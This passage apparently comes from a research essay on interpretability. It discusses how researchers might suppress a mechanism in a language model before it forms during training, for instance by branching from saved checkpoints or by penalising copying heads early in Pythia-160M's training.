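To suppress a mechanism before it forms, researchers also have to describe it precisely. They can't just name a head, because the mechanism may form in a different head in each run. Chen and colleagues could penalise a pattern in any head, but only after a program had marked the grammatical relations in all of Wikipedia. Few mechanisms in large models are defined that precisely, and a vague penalty is likely to damage other abilities.

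Branching from a saved checkpoint would reduce the compute needed. If the files include the optimiser's state, which records recent gradients, researchers can resume training from shortly before a mechanism forms and change only what follows. Wen and colleagues did this with OLMo 3 for a single training step. A useful intervention would have to run for much longer, and branching can't test a mechanism that had already formed by the first public checkpoint.

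The copying heads in Pythia-160M are a more practical target, since Dahiya and Blondin have already retrained a model of that size. Researchers could penalise the copying of repeated names for only the first 2,000 steps of training. If the suppressing heads then appeared later than usual, that would suggest that copying is a precursor of suppression, while if they appeared earlier, that would suggest that the two compete.
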